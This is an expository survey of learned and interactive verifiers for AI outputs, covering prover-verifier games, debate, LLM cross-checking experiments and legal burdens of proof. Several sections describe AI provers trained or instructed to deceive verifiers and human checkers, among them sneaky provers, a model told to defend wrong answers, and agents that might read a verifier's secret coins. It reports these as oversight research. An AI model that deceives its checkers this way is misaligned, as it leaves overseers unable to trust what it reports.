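*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) uses a hand-written verifier and trains only the prover, which it calls a Self-Proving Model. Soundness, which means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s, is therefore a property of the verifier's program. Once proved, it holds however badly the model's training goes.

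The guarantee about true claims is weaker. A trained model won't match the honest prover perfectly, so classical completeness doesn't apply to it. Amit and colleagues therefore measure β, the probability that the model answers a question and convinces the verifier, averaged over questions from some distribution. The title of the paper's conference version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), refers to this difference between the two guarantees.

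A model with a given β answers at least a fraction β − s of the questions correctly. If β is 90% and s is 1%, at least 89% of its answers are right. Users can also learn something about a particular answer from the verifier's decision, which they can't from an average accuracy. If the verifier rejects an answer, Amit and colleagues suggest generating another or finding a better model. But s applies to each attempt separately. If the model always gets a certain question wrong and the user tries 100 times with s at 1%, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one wrong answer could be as high as 63%. The designer needs to make s small enough for the number of attempts users will make.

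Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the model. In the first, the model learns to imitate accepted conversations. In the second, it is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts. They prove that the first method converges under convexity assumptions, which large neural networks don't generally meet. If training fails, users get more rejections, but the bound on false acceptance doesn't change. The main restriction is that somebody has to be able to write the verifier.

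Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, try to keep guarantees for every claim while letting the verifier learn. They proved that Anil and colleagues' equivalence between equilibria and sound, complete protocols can fail once its restrictions on the players are relaxed. One problem with an average loss is that it can be low even when the verifier almost always errs on a particular claim. Suppose rule A accepts each false claim with probability 1%, while rule B errs on only one false claim in a thousand, which a prover can get it to accept 99% of the time. Rule B has the lower average error, about 0.1%, and the lower average logarithmic loss, so a verifier that minimises either will choose B, although a prover with the right false claim will almost always succeed against it. This can't happen if the loss is exactly zero, because the average is zero only if the loss is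 zero on every claim that can occur.

Hammond and Adam-Day replace the average with the worst case. T is the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and F is its highest on any false one. The verifier minimises T + F, and the prover minimises T − F. F is now 1% for rule A and 99% for rule B, so the verifier prefers A. With these losses, a protocol is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The two sides can also exchange several messages, which lets the verifier ask questions. In complexity theory, this expands the class of problems the protocol can verify from NP to PSPACE.

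Ordinary training minimises average loss over examples, which may not ensure good performance in the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day show that it does if the worst case in the data resembles the worst case overall, and if the rule with the best average also does nearly as well as possible in its worst case. They note that these conditions don't always hold. Alternatively, a third player could search for the claims on which the verifier does worst, but it would have to be able to produce any possible claim.

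They tested the idea on pairs of graphs with about ten points each. With several rounds of messages, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Under Anil and colleagues' single-message protocol it did not improve, because it could not pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. In a second experiment on detecting bugs in Python programs, the multi-round protocol raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Neither experiment used the more advanced training methods the theory calls for, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the work in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

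The completeness and soundness guarantees of Wäldchen and colleagues' Merlin-Arthur classifiers are both averages over the images in a class. A network called Arthur classifies an image from a few of its pixels. One prover, Merlin, selects pixels that help Arthur name the right class, and another, Morgana, selects pixels that lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which prover selected the pixels, and it can answer "Don't know". In each class, Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels with probability at least 1 − c and the wrong class from Morgana's pixels with probability at most s.

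Anyone can estimate both numbers from test data. But s describes one particular Morgana, and a weak Morgana makes any verifier look sound. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore take her strength into account when they calculate how reliably Merlin's pixels indicate the class:

precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks/B), where k = κ/α.

Here precision is the average probability that another image containing the same pixels belongs to the same class. B measures how unequal the classes are in size, and is 1 if they are equal. α compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on images where she could use the same pixels as he does. With c = 5%, s = 1% and equal classes, the guaranteed precision is about 94% for k = 1, 85% for k = 10 and 44% for k = 100, the last of which is below the 50% expected from chance.

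The number κ measures a quirk in the data that can make meaningless evidence look good. Suppose one class has six images that each show a different fish, plus one image that shows six different fruits. The other class has six images that each show one of those fruits, plus one image that shows all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur will be right on 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can mislead him only on the other two. Yet each particular fish or fruit appears in one image of each class, so seeing it is no evidence of the class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a later extension of the design, explains that a large κ lets Merlin use such features while completeness and soundness both remain high. In this example κ is 6, but Wäldchen and colleagues can't confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset.

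The table compares the designs. The entries for the first three describe an exact equilibrium.

| Design | Limit on false acceptance covers | Acceptance of true claims covers |
|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | Every available prover and every case | At least one prover, in every case |
| Helpful and sneaky provers | Provers of the same model family, on every problem | The trained prover, which must also solve every problem |
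| Solver and translator | Every possible solution to every problem | The trained translator, whenever its answer is right |
| Self-Proving Models | Every prover and every question, with error at most s | The trained model, on average over questions |
| Neural interactive proofs | Every allowed prover and every false claim, with a small error | The trained prover, on every true claim, with a small error |
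| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | One trained adversary, on average in each class | The trained Merlin, on average in each class |

### The price of never accepting a false step

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) count the mistakes a verifier makes while it is still learning, a number that a theorem about equilibria leaves open. Their learner starts with a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right. In each round it sees a problem and a chain of reasoning, and it either accepts the chain or names the first wrong step. An expert then reveals the correct verdict. The reasoning can come from any source, including one that adapts to the learner's earlier decisions.

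If both kinds of error count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates it hasn't ruled out. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those candidates were wrong, and it discards them. It therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which is 10 for 1,024 candidates.

A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate would reject it. A mistaken rejection may rule out only one candidate, so the learner can make up to |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 with 1,024 candidates. Some sets of candidates require this many. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 arguments is invalid, and each candidate rejects a different one. As the valid arguments arrive one by one, the cautious learner must reject each of them until only one candidate is left. A learner allowed one false acceptance could accept every argument until the expert corrected it, and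 so identify the invalid argument after a single mistake.

Balcan and colleagues also give a general bound for a learner that may make up to k false acceptances. Its total number of mistakes is at most the largest m for which

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For 1,024 candidates this gives the following limits.

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
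|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

Most of the extra mistaken rejections thus come from forbidding the first false acceptance. But their number also depends on which candidates are in the set, not just how many. In a river-crossing puzzle with ten possible moves, each either allowed or forbidden, there are also 1,024 possible sets of rules. A learner can accept only the moves it knows are allowed. It then never accepts a forbidden move, and it makes at most ten mistaken rejections, because each one teaches it a new allowed move. At the other extreme, Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite set of candidates, based on directions in d-dimensional space, for which a learner that allows fewer than d − 1 false acceptances may go on making mistaken rejections forever.

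In an earlier paper, *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Balcan and colleagues considered problems drawn from a fixed distribution and sought guarantees for any chain of reasoning about them. They report that perfect soundness takes a lot of data in this setting too, since the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

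Mistaken rejections may be acceptable if the prover can try again. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right in a 20-step argument. It gets the whole argument right about once in a million attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and allows up to 15 tries at each one, the model fails to complete the argument less than 0.1% of the time. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version for learned verifiers, in which the combined system can also answer "I don't know". The verifier's soundness mistakes during learning determine the bound on how often the system produces wrong reasoning, which is zero if the verifier makes no such mistakes. Its completeness mistakes add to the bound on how often the system gives up.

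However, a mistaken rejection can also lead to a false acceptance later. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which it often proposes a particular invalid one. Records of the model working with a perfect verifier would almost never contain this invalid step, because a perfect verifier never rejects a correct step. A verifier that learns from m such records must either reject a substantial share of correct reasoning or falsely accept at a rate of at least about d/m, where d measures the complexity of the candidate set. If the verifier instead learns from its own conversations with the model, the false acceptance rate falls to about 1/m. With d = 100 and m = 10,000, these rates are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

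## Experiments with trained provers, verifiers and human checkers

The theorems about learned verifiers describe what happens at equilibrium or after many mistakes have been corrected, and real training may not reach either point. Experiments can measure how close real models come, but they give a different kind of evidence about soundness errors than about completeness errors.

Completeness requires only that some prover can get each true claim accepted, so a prover that succeeds on 950 of 1,000 true claims demonstrates completeness for those 950. Its 50 failures are weak evidence against completeness, because a better prover might have succeeded on them. Soundness has to hold against every prover, so one attack that works reliably refutes it, but failed attacks cannot establish it, however many are tried.

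Testing a verifier against one attacker bounds only that attacker's success rate. If the attacker fails on each of 300 randomly chosen false claims, its success rate on such claims is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Another attacker, trained for longer, might fool the same verifier every time.

### Helpful and sneaky provers in training

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested their game of helpful and sneaky provers with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. A program judged correctness by comparing each final answer with the known one. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half, in several rounds. Each round began with a fresh verifier, which learned from a mixture of right and wrong solutions by earlier provers. A fresh prover then trained against it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward.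 Only the solutions carried over to the next round.

The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and its reward depended on how the verifier scored each one relative to the batch average. A solution that scored v points above the average added v to the prover's reward if it suited the prover's role and subtracted v if it didn't. A solution that didn't score above the average subtracted 1. The sneaky prover therefore gained points for wrong solutions that the verifier scored above average, and the helpful prover lost points for them.

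If the helpful and sneaky provers write in different styles, the verifier can do well by recognising the style, without checking any maths. To test for this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell the two provers apart. It succeeded almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. With an alternative reward, which gave the same fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit the prover's role, the styles stayed easy to tell apart, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool.

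The relative size of the prover and verifier also affected training. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth, it became unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the provers were accurate but their output was hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, replacing a weak verifier with a copy of the prover could make soundness harder to achieve.

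### How hard the verifier was to fool

Because one model played both provers, training for one role could have made it worse at the other. A verifier might then look robust only because its opponent was weak. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. They trained one group with the original reward, another with the alternative reward, and a third with a reward for high scores, whether or not its solutions were right.

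The researchers measured how many training steps each attacker needed to succeed. For the first two kinds of attacker, success meant that 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and that these scored as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the third, it meant that fewer than 20% of solutions were correct. Attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. After the first round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers one hundredth the size of the prover. Verifiers one thousandth its size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attacker until the last of the five rounds.

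These results measure the resources an attack needs, not a false acceptance rate. The verifier gave scores, with no fixed threshold for accepting a solution. An attacker that fooled it completely on a tenth of the problems but failed on the rest would have counted as unsuccessful because its average score would have been too low. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test every sneaky prover in the model family.

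They also tested the verifier on the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. They gave it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to a problem and checked whether the one it scored highest was right. Verifiers from later rounds chose a right solution more often. This test is useful for picking the best of many honest attempts, but none of the solutions were written to fool the verifier.

### Human checkers with 45 seconds

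The small verifier was a stand-in for people, so Kirchner and colleagues also asked 75 paid checkers to judge solutions. The checkers had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and were never told whether they had judged correctly. Half the solutions were correct. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the study had 15,983 judgements.

When a prover was trained only for correct answers, people became slower and less accurate at checking its solutions as training went on. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible, even though the answers were right. With the helpful prover, the checkers' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were right.

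Only the checkers' overall accuracy is reported. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions,

accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)/2.

If half the solutions are wrong, an accuracy of 80% could mean that people misjudged 20% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, or that they accepted 40% of the wrong solutions and rejected none of the right ones. An overseer worried about accepting wrong solutions would regard these as very different results.

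The wrong solutions in this study were also mistakes by provers trained to give correct answers. The evidence on deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot, in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions started fairly high but fell over the rounds. Nearly all of those solutions were wrong by design, so the drop suggests that people's false acceptance rate rose.

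Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the pilot. People judged the solutions in the order of the training rounds over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later judgements. Tiredness could produce the same fall in accuracy as better deception. The abstract still lists this fall as a finding, alongside the improvement on helpful solutions, which has much better support.

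If the fall is real, it is a reason for caution about using the small verifier as a stand-in for human checkers, because the sneaky prover became better at fooling people as a by-product of learning to fool the verifier. An independent check with GPT-4 fits this account. It found that sneaky solutions from later rounds still contained at least one clearly bad passage but were otherwise more sound, so a person with 45 seconds to check a solution may never reach the bad passage.

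### The legibility tax

The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check than those of the prover trained only for correctness, but fewer of them were right, a loss known as the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the other prover.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much better the checking becomes. Suppose checkers accept 90% of right solutions from either prover, but accept half of the wrong solutions from the more accurate prover and only a tenth of those from the readable one. If the more accurate prover gives 1,000 solutions, 800 of them right, checkers accept 720 right and 100 wrong. If the readable prover gives 1,000, 600 of them right, they accept 540 right and 40 wrong. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong falls from 12% to 7%, but checkers accept 180 fewer right ones. Nobody can do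 this calculation for the real experiment because the two error rates were not reported.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might exaggerate the legibility tax, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee gave these tasks to two models, a solver and a translator, which both started from Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters). Their verifier started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. All three models worked on grade-school maths.

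| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One prover, trained much as in the older method | 22.3% |

The translator scored 56.9% and the solver 57.0%, a difference of one problem. The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy could not have fallen much. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%. The table therefore shows that translation barely changed accuracy, and the case for the method depends on whether the translations are easier to check.

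The evidence on that point is thin. In the second of two training rounds, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong proofs than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The faithful translations also became shorter and better organised. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, and they report no rates of false acceptance or false rejection for the verifier.

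Kim and Lee offer another explanation for the older method's low score. In their version of it, the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator received a complete solution of up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The experiment therefore changed two things at once, and the extra reasoning may account for much of the 35-point difference. They suggest giving the older method's prover the same room to reason first, which would show how much of the tax comes from requiring one model to be both correct and checkable.

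### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. In this protocol, the estimator assigns probabilities to subclaims and the prover has to show where those probabilities are wrong. The test used multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The prover and estimator started from the same model with 1 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final subclaim was true.

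The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The prover trained once for every five estimator updates, in line with the protocol designers' advice to update the estimator more often.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probability errors varied widely between batches. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters went no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave these subclaims probabilities near one half even though it could read the passage.

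Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the protocol, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The completeness theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim into relevant subclaims and tell whether each is true, which this prover plainly couldn't do. The soundness theorem implies that a good estimator exists, and a small model's failure to find one is weak evidence about whether one does.

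The prover also had little opportunity to change. Training ran for at most 100 batches and only one update in five went to the prover, so it received no more than 20 updates, and it was penalized for departing from the original model. The run with the largest model took four days for 120 batches. The debates were also short, so they left out the long chains of dependent subclaims in which obfuscated arguments arise, and Guan and Hou did not test deliberately hidden flaws.

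The experiment does show a practical problem with training the prover and the estimator together. Incoherent subclaims are hard for the judge to assess, so its verdicts become noisy. The estimator then learns little from them, and the prover's reward depends little on the quality of its arguments. Guan and Hou recommend testing the judge first, then training the estimator on a clean set of subclaims before it faces a prover that is also learning. Without some preparation of this kind, the failure of a larger experiment would not be evidence against the protocol itself.

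### Checking answers without training

Many overseers use finished models and can't train a prover to be checkable. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, asked whether a conversation modelled on an interactive proof helps them. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims. Another, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest subclaim. If the verifier hasn't decided after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected. The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

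On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, answers that passed this test were right more often than the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, 97.6% of accepted answers were right, against 62.8% of the others. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its smaller Flash-Lite model, the figures were 97.3% and 90.7%. Flash-Lite's acceptance added little information, because most of the answers it rejected were also right.

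The difference in accuracy can hide large changes in the two errors. The table gives both errors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover, calculated from the published accuracy figures and the share of answers accepted. It counts every answer outside the confident group as not accepted.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier | 24 of 46 (52%) | 24 of 152 (16%) |
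| Haiku, which must challenge at least once | 13 of 40 (33%) | 42 of 158 (27%) |
| Sonnet checks itself in a single reply | 20 of 42 (48%) | 52 of 156 (33%) |
| Eight separate Sonnet answers that all agree | 12 of 33 (36%) | 35 of 165 (21%) |

In the plain version, the verifier accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Even so, 84% of accepted answers were right, mainly because Sonnet was usually right to begin with. Requiring at least one challenge cut false acceptances considerably and increased false rejections, but the accuracy difference between accepted and other answers fell only from 32 to 29 percentage points.

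The method in the last row uses no verifier and accepts an answer only if the same model gives it in all eight samples. Its errors are comparable to those of the version with a compulsory challenge, but it uses eight model calls per question instead of about six. Sedoc and colleagues found that the two methods catch different mistakes. The verifier with a compulsory challenge rejected 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which the eight samples agreed. Combining the methods could therefore work better than either, but the experiment gives little reason to think that argument alone is a stronger check than repetition.

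Answers that the verifier accepts can also be less accurate than the others. The experiment used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. With Sonnet as prover and Haiku as verifier, 15.2% of accepted answers were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku knew enough to challenge the easier answers but accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. With the stronger GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers were 28 percentage points more accurate than the rest overall, but less accurate on the 25 engineering questions.

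If that explanation is right, the burden of proof moved from the prover to the verifier during the conversation. Under the rules, the verifier was supposed to accept only specific, verifiable and consistent subclaims, and to reject if it ran out of turns. But a verifier that accepts whatever it can't fault accepts by default, so it has to find the flaw itself, which is hardest on the questions where it most needs help.

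Sedoc and colleagues claim no formal guarantees. Their method assumes that the prover defends the answer it rates highest, so a deceptive prover requires a different test.

### Counting false acceptances and false rejections

The same three researchers reported both errors in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published later in 2026. They treated the prover's first answer as the claim, then counted how often the verifier accepted it unchanged.

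| Questions | Prover and verifier | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 50 of 151 (33%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 70 of 153 (46%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 81 of 190 (43%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 72 of 96 (75%) |
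| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 57 of 215 (27%) |

GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 4% of wrong answers, but it rejected nearly half of the right ones. The 4% is based on only 45 wrong answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair accepted a slightly larger share of wrong answers than Sonnet and Haiku did. Even so, a much larger share of the answers it accepted were correct, because its prover was right more often and its verifier recognised many more of the right answers.

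The first row disagrees sharply with the earlier paper, whose figures for the same pair imply 24 false acceptances out of 46. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In the later figures, Haiku accepts fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, as a stricter verifier would. An overseer should therefore assume that an error rate applies only to the models, instructions and runs that produced it.

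To test deception, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which wasn't told about this instruction, accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1%. When the researchers also instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and told it that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

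These rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. But the honest mistakes come only from questions that Sonnet got wrong, which are probably hard for Haiku too. The deception test also includes all the easier questions, on which Haiku may have known the answer. Averaging over easy and hard questions can make a verifier look safer than it is on the questions where someone would most want to deceive it.

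*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that neither test estimates soundness, because both cover only one prescribed strategy. Sonnet never trained against Haiku and had only its instructions and the conversation to work with, whereas the sneaky provers in the maths experiment had thousands of training steps to find a verifier's weaknesses.

### What a test with people would have to measure

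The theoretical part of the same paper allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that the person does so. In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always lets the claim through. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

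1 − c(1 − q).

If the person accepts only after n passes, they accept a false claim with probability at most this number to the power n. A true claim must also pass every check, so if an honest prover gives an adequate reply with probability at least a each time, the person accepts the claim with probability at least (ac)ⁿ.

If q = 20%, c = 98% and the prover always replies adequately, the chance of false acceptance after two checks is at most 4.7% and the chance of false rejection is at most 4%. With ten checks, the first limit falls below one in four million, but the second rises to about 18% because an imperfect checker has more chances to reject a true claim.

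Sometimes no number of checks both keeps false acceptance low and gives a useful guarantee that true claims will be accepted. In the paper's example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements, checking one at random each time. If the schedule violates only one requirement and the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, each check has a 0.9% chance of finding the violation. The organiser needs more than 300 checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%. Over that many checks, the organiser is almost certain to make a mistake, so the theorem's guarantee for true claims is no longer useful.

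Nobody has yet measured c for people checking an AI system in this way. An average wouldn't be enough, because the theorem requires a value that holds after every possible conversation, even if the prover words its replies to make the person's job harder. The paper proposes a study that would compare one thorough review with a series of small checks requiring the same total effort. It would record both errors and which checks people carried out, so that when a true claim failed, researchers could tell whether the prover gave poor evidence or the person misread good evidence.

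### Provers that face a proven verifier

An experimenter doesn't need to test soundness if the verifier has already been proved sound. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such verifiers with language-model agents, which can write and run programs as they work. Their 100 test cases include 40 multi-round interactive proofs. For each of these, they calculated an upper bound on the probability of false acceptance that is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million. An honest prover that follows the right strategy is never rejected in five of the six families of problems, and its risk of rejection in the sixth is below one in 10 billion.

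One family is the graph non-isomorphism protocol, in which 24 coin tosses must stay secret. An agent with access to a computer might find them by reading the verifier's files, which the theorem doesn't cover. Shu and colleagues therefore kept private files out of the agent's workspace and counted a pass only if a later audit found that the record was valid and the agent had stayed within its permitted resources.

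Every claim in the test was true, so the scores measure only whether an agent could get a true claim accepted. Each agent had ten minutes and one attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, passing 62 of 100 cases and 24 of the 40 interactive proofs. The lowest-scoring agent, based on Kimi K3, passed 22 cases and 3 of the interactive proofs.

A verifier that was almost perfectly complete in theory thus failed to accept 38 of 100 true claims from the best agent and 78 from the weakest. The designers kept only cases that a strong model could solve when it knew the hidden method and that at least one weaker model failed, so these failure rates aren't typical. They do show that a rejection is weak evidence that a claim is false when the prover lacks time or skill.

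The agents failed partly because they had trouble carrying out the procedure. In 8 of Sol's 16 failed interactive proofs, the agent found the right method but didn't complete the proof. The same was true of 7 of the 31 failures by its sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra. In some runs, the agent broke the rules for exchanging messages or mismanaged its tools and time.

Advice to the prover made a large difference. With the standard instructions, Terra passed 9 of the 40 interactive proofs. Practical tips, such as recording the verifier's messages and saving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. General hints about the mathematical approach left it at 9, because Terra chose a sound method more often but then failed to carry it out. When the instructions explained how the problem had been built and outlined a strategy, Terra passed 22. This reduced the number of true claims that failed from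 31 to 18 without any change to the verifier.

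## How courts allocate burdens of proof, and what studies of them show

A party with a true claim can lose in court for much the same reasons the agents failed to prove theirs, such as running out of time or presenting a good case badly. For each issue, courts decide which party bears this risk.

### One murder trial, step by step

In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor trace the burdens of proof through an imagined murder trial. They define murder as killing with intent, except in self-defence.

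1. The prosecution has the burden of production for the killing and the intent. If it offers no evidence on one of them, the judge rules against it without a jury considering the matter. Here it has evidence of both.
2. The prosecution doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence, so the accused has to raise self-defence and offer some evidence of it. A witness says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife.
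3. The judge decides whether reasonable people could disagree about self-defence on this evidence. If they couldn't, the accused loses on that issue. If they could, the issue goes to the jury, and the prosecution now has to persuade the jury that there was no self-defence.
4. The prosecution calls a second witness, who says that the accused had time to run away.
5. The defence shows that this witness was a friend of the victim.

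The accused has to raise self-defence but never has to prove it. If the jury is left with a reasonable doubt about whether the accused acted in self-defence, it must acquit.

At each point in the trial, one side would probably lose if the evidence stopped there, so that side has a reason to produce more. Prakken and Sartor call this the tactical burden. No rule assigns it, and each side has to estimate whether it is losing. In the example, it falls on the accused after the first step, on the prosecution after the knife testimony, on the accused again after the second witness, and then on the prosecution again. Prakken and Sartor point out in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* that evenly balanced evidence defeats the side that has to persuade. The tactical burden is therefore heavier for the prosecution, since the accused only needs to restore doubt.

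Prakken and Sartor think that the burden of production never shifts, because it ends once a party has met it. Lawyers who describe it as moving back and forth are, they say, describing the tactical burden. The Michigan Courts' guide describes the burden of production as shifting, so readers can't assume that the term means the same thing in every legal text.

Civil cases divide the burdens differently. Suppose a claimant sues on a contract, and the defendant replies that she was insane when she accepted the offer. Under Dutch and Italian law, the defendant must persuade the court of this as well as raise it. She produces a medical statement, and the claimant questions whether it is genuine. If the judge can't decide whether she was insane, he or she must find for the claimant, although a jury equally unsure about self-defence in a criminal case would acquit.

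| Issue | Who must offer evidence first | Who loses if the evidence is balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Killing and intent | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Self-defence | Accused | Prosecution |
| Offer and acceptance | Claimant | Claimant |
| Insanity when accepting the offer | Defendant | Defendant |

Some courts depart from these general rules. In *Martin v. Ohio* (1987), for instance, the US Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make defendants prove self-defence. The allocation can also become the main dispute in a case, as it did in *Schaffer v. Weast*. Prakken and Sartor's 2007 logic therefore lets each side argue about who has the burden as well as about the facts.

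### Presumptions and unfinished proofs

A presumption lets a party establish one fact by proving another. Someone who proves that they bought a car and took delivery of it doesn't have to prove that they have owned it every day since. The other side has to show that something ended the ownership. Similarly, if witnesses saw a man enter a house at 4.30 and leave at 5.00, their testimony supports the conclusion that he was inside at 4.45, when a murder took place there.

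How the other side must respond to a presumption depends on where it comes from. In a civil case, a defendant who relies on an exception to a legal rule, such as insanity, generally has to prove it, but one who disputes an everyday generalisation only has to raise enough doubt. For example, if two witnesses testify that a defendant accepted an offer, the court will probably believe them because witnesses who agree are usually right. She can respond by undermining their credibility and does not have to prove that she refused the offer.

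A party can also lose before anyone offers evidence. Gordon and Walton, in *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens*, add two early burdens to the usual ones. The claimant must first state facts that would, if true, entitle it to a remedy, and the defendant must then deny them. A defendant who doesn't deny an allegation concedes it.

Their model also limits what a party can leave to the judge. An argument counts only if it has been put forward at that stage, and the audience, meaning the judge or jury, must either already accept each premise or find that it meets the standard of proof that applies to it. A claimant who hands over 50,000 invoices and leaves the judge to discover the fraud therefore hasn't met its burden, even if a long enough search would produce a complete proof. A US appeals court took the same view in *United States v. Dunkel* (1991), where it declined to search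 a party's papers for arguments. Prakken and Sartor are less strict and allow the adjudicator to add arguments before deciding, though a judge who adds many relieves one side of part of its burden.

### How sure the court must be

We can use decision theory to derive a standard of proof from the harm that each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, A the harm of wrongly accepting it, and R the harm of wrongly rejecting it, with both harms measured relative to a correct decision.

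If the court finds for the claimant, it errs when the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it finds against the claimant, it errs when the claim is true, and the expected cost is pR. Finding for the claimant is better when

pR > (1 − p)A,

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + R).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the ordinary civil standard. For criminal trials, many writers start from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The formula also gives the ratio implied by a threshold, so a court that convicted at 81% would be treating a wrongful conviction as a little over four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

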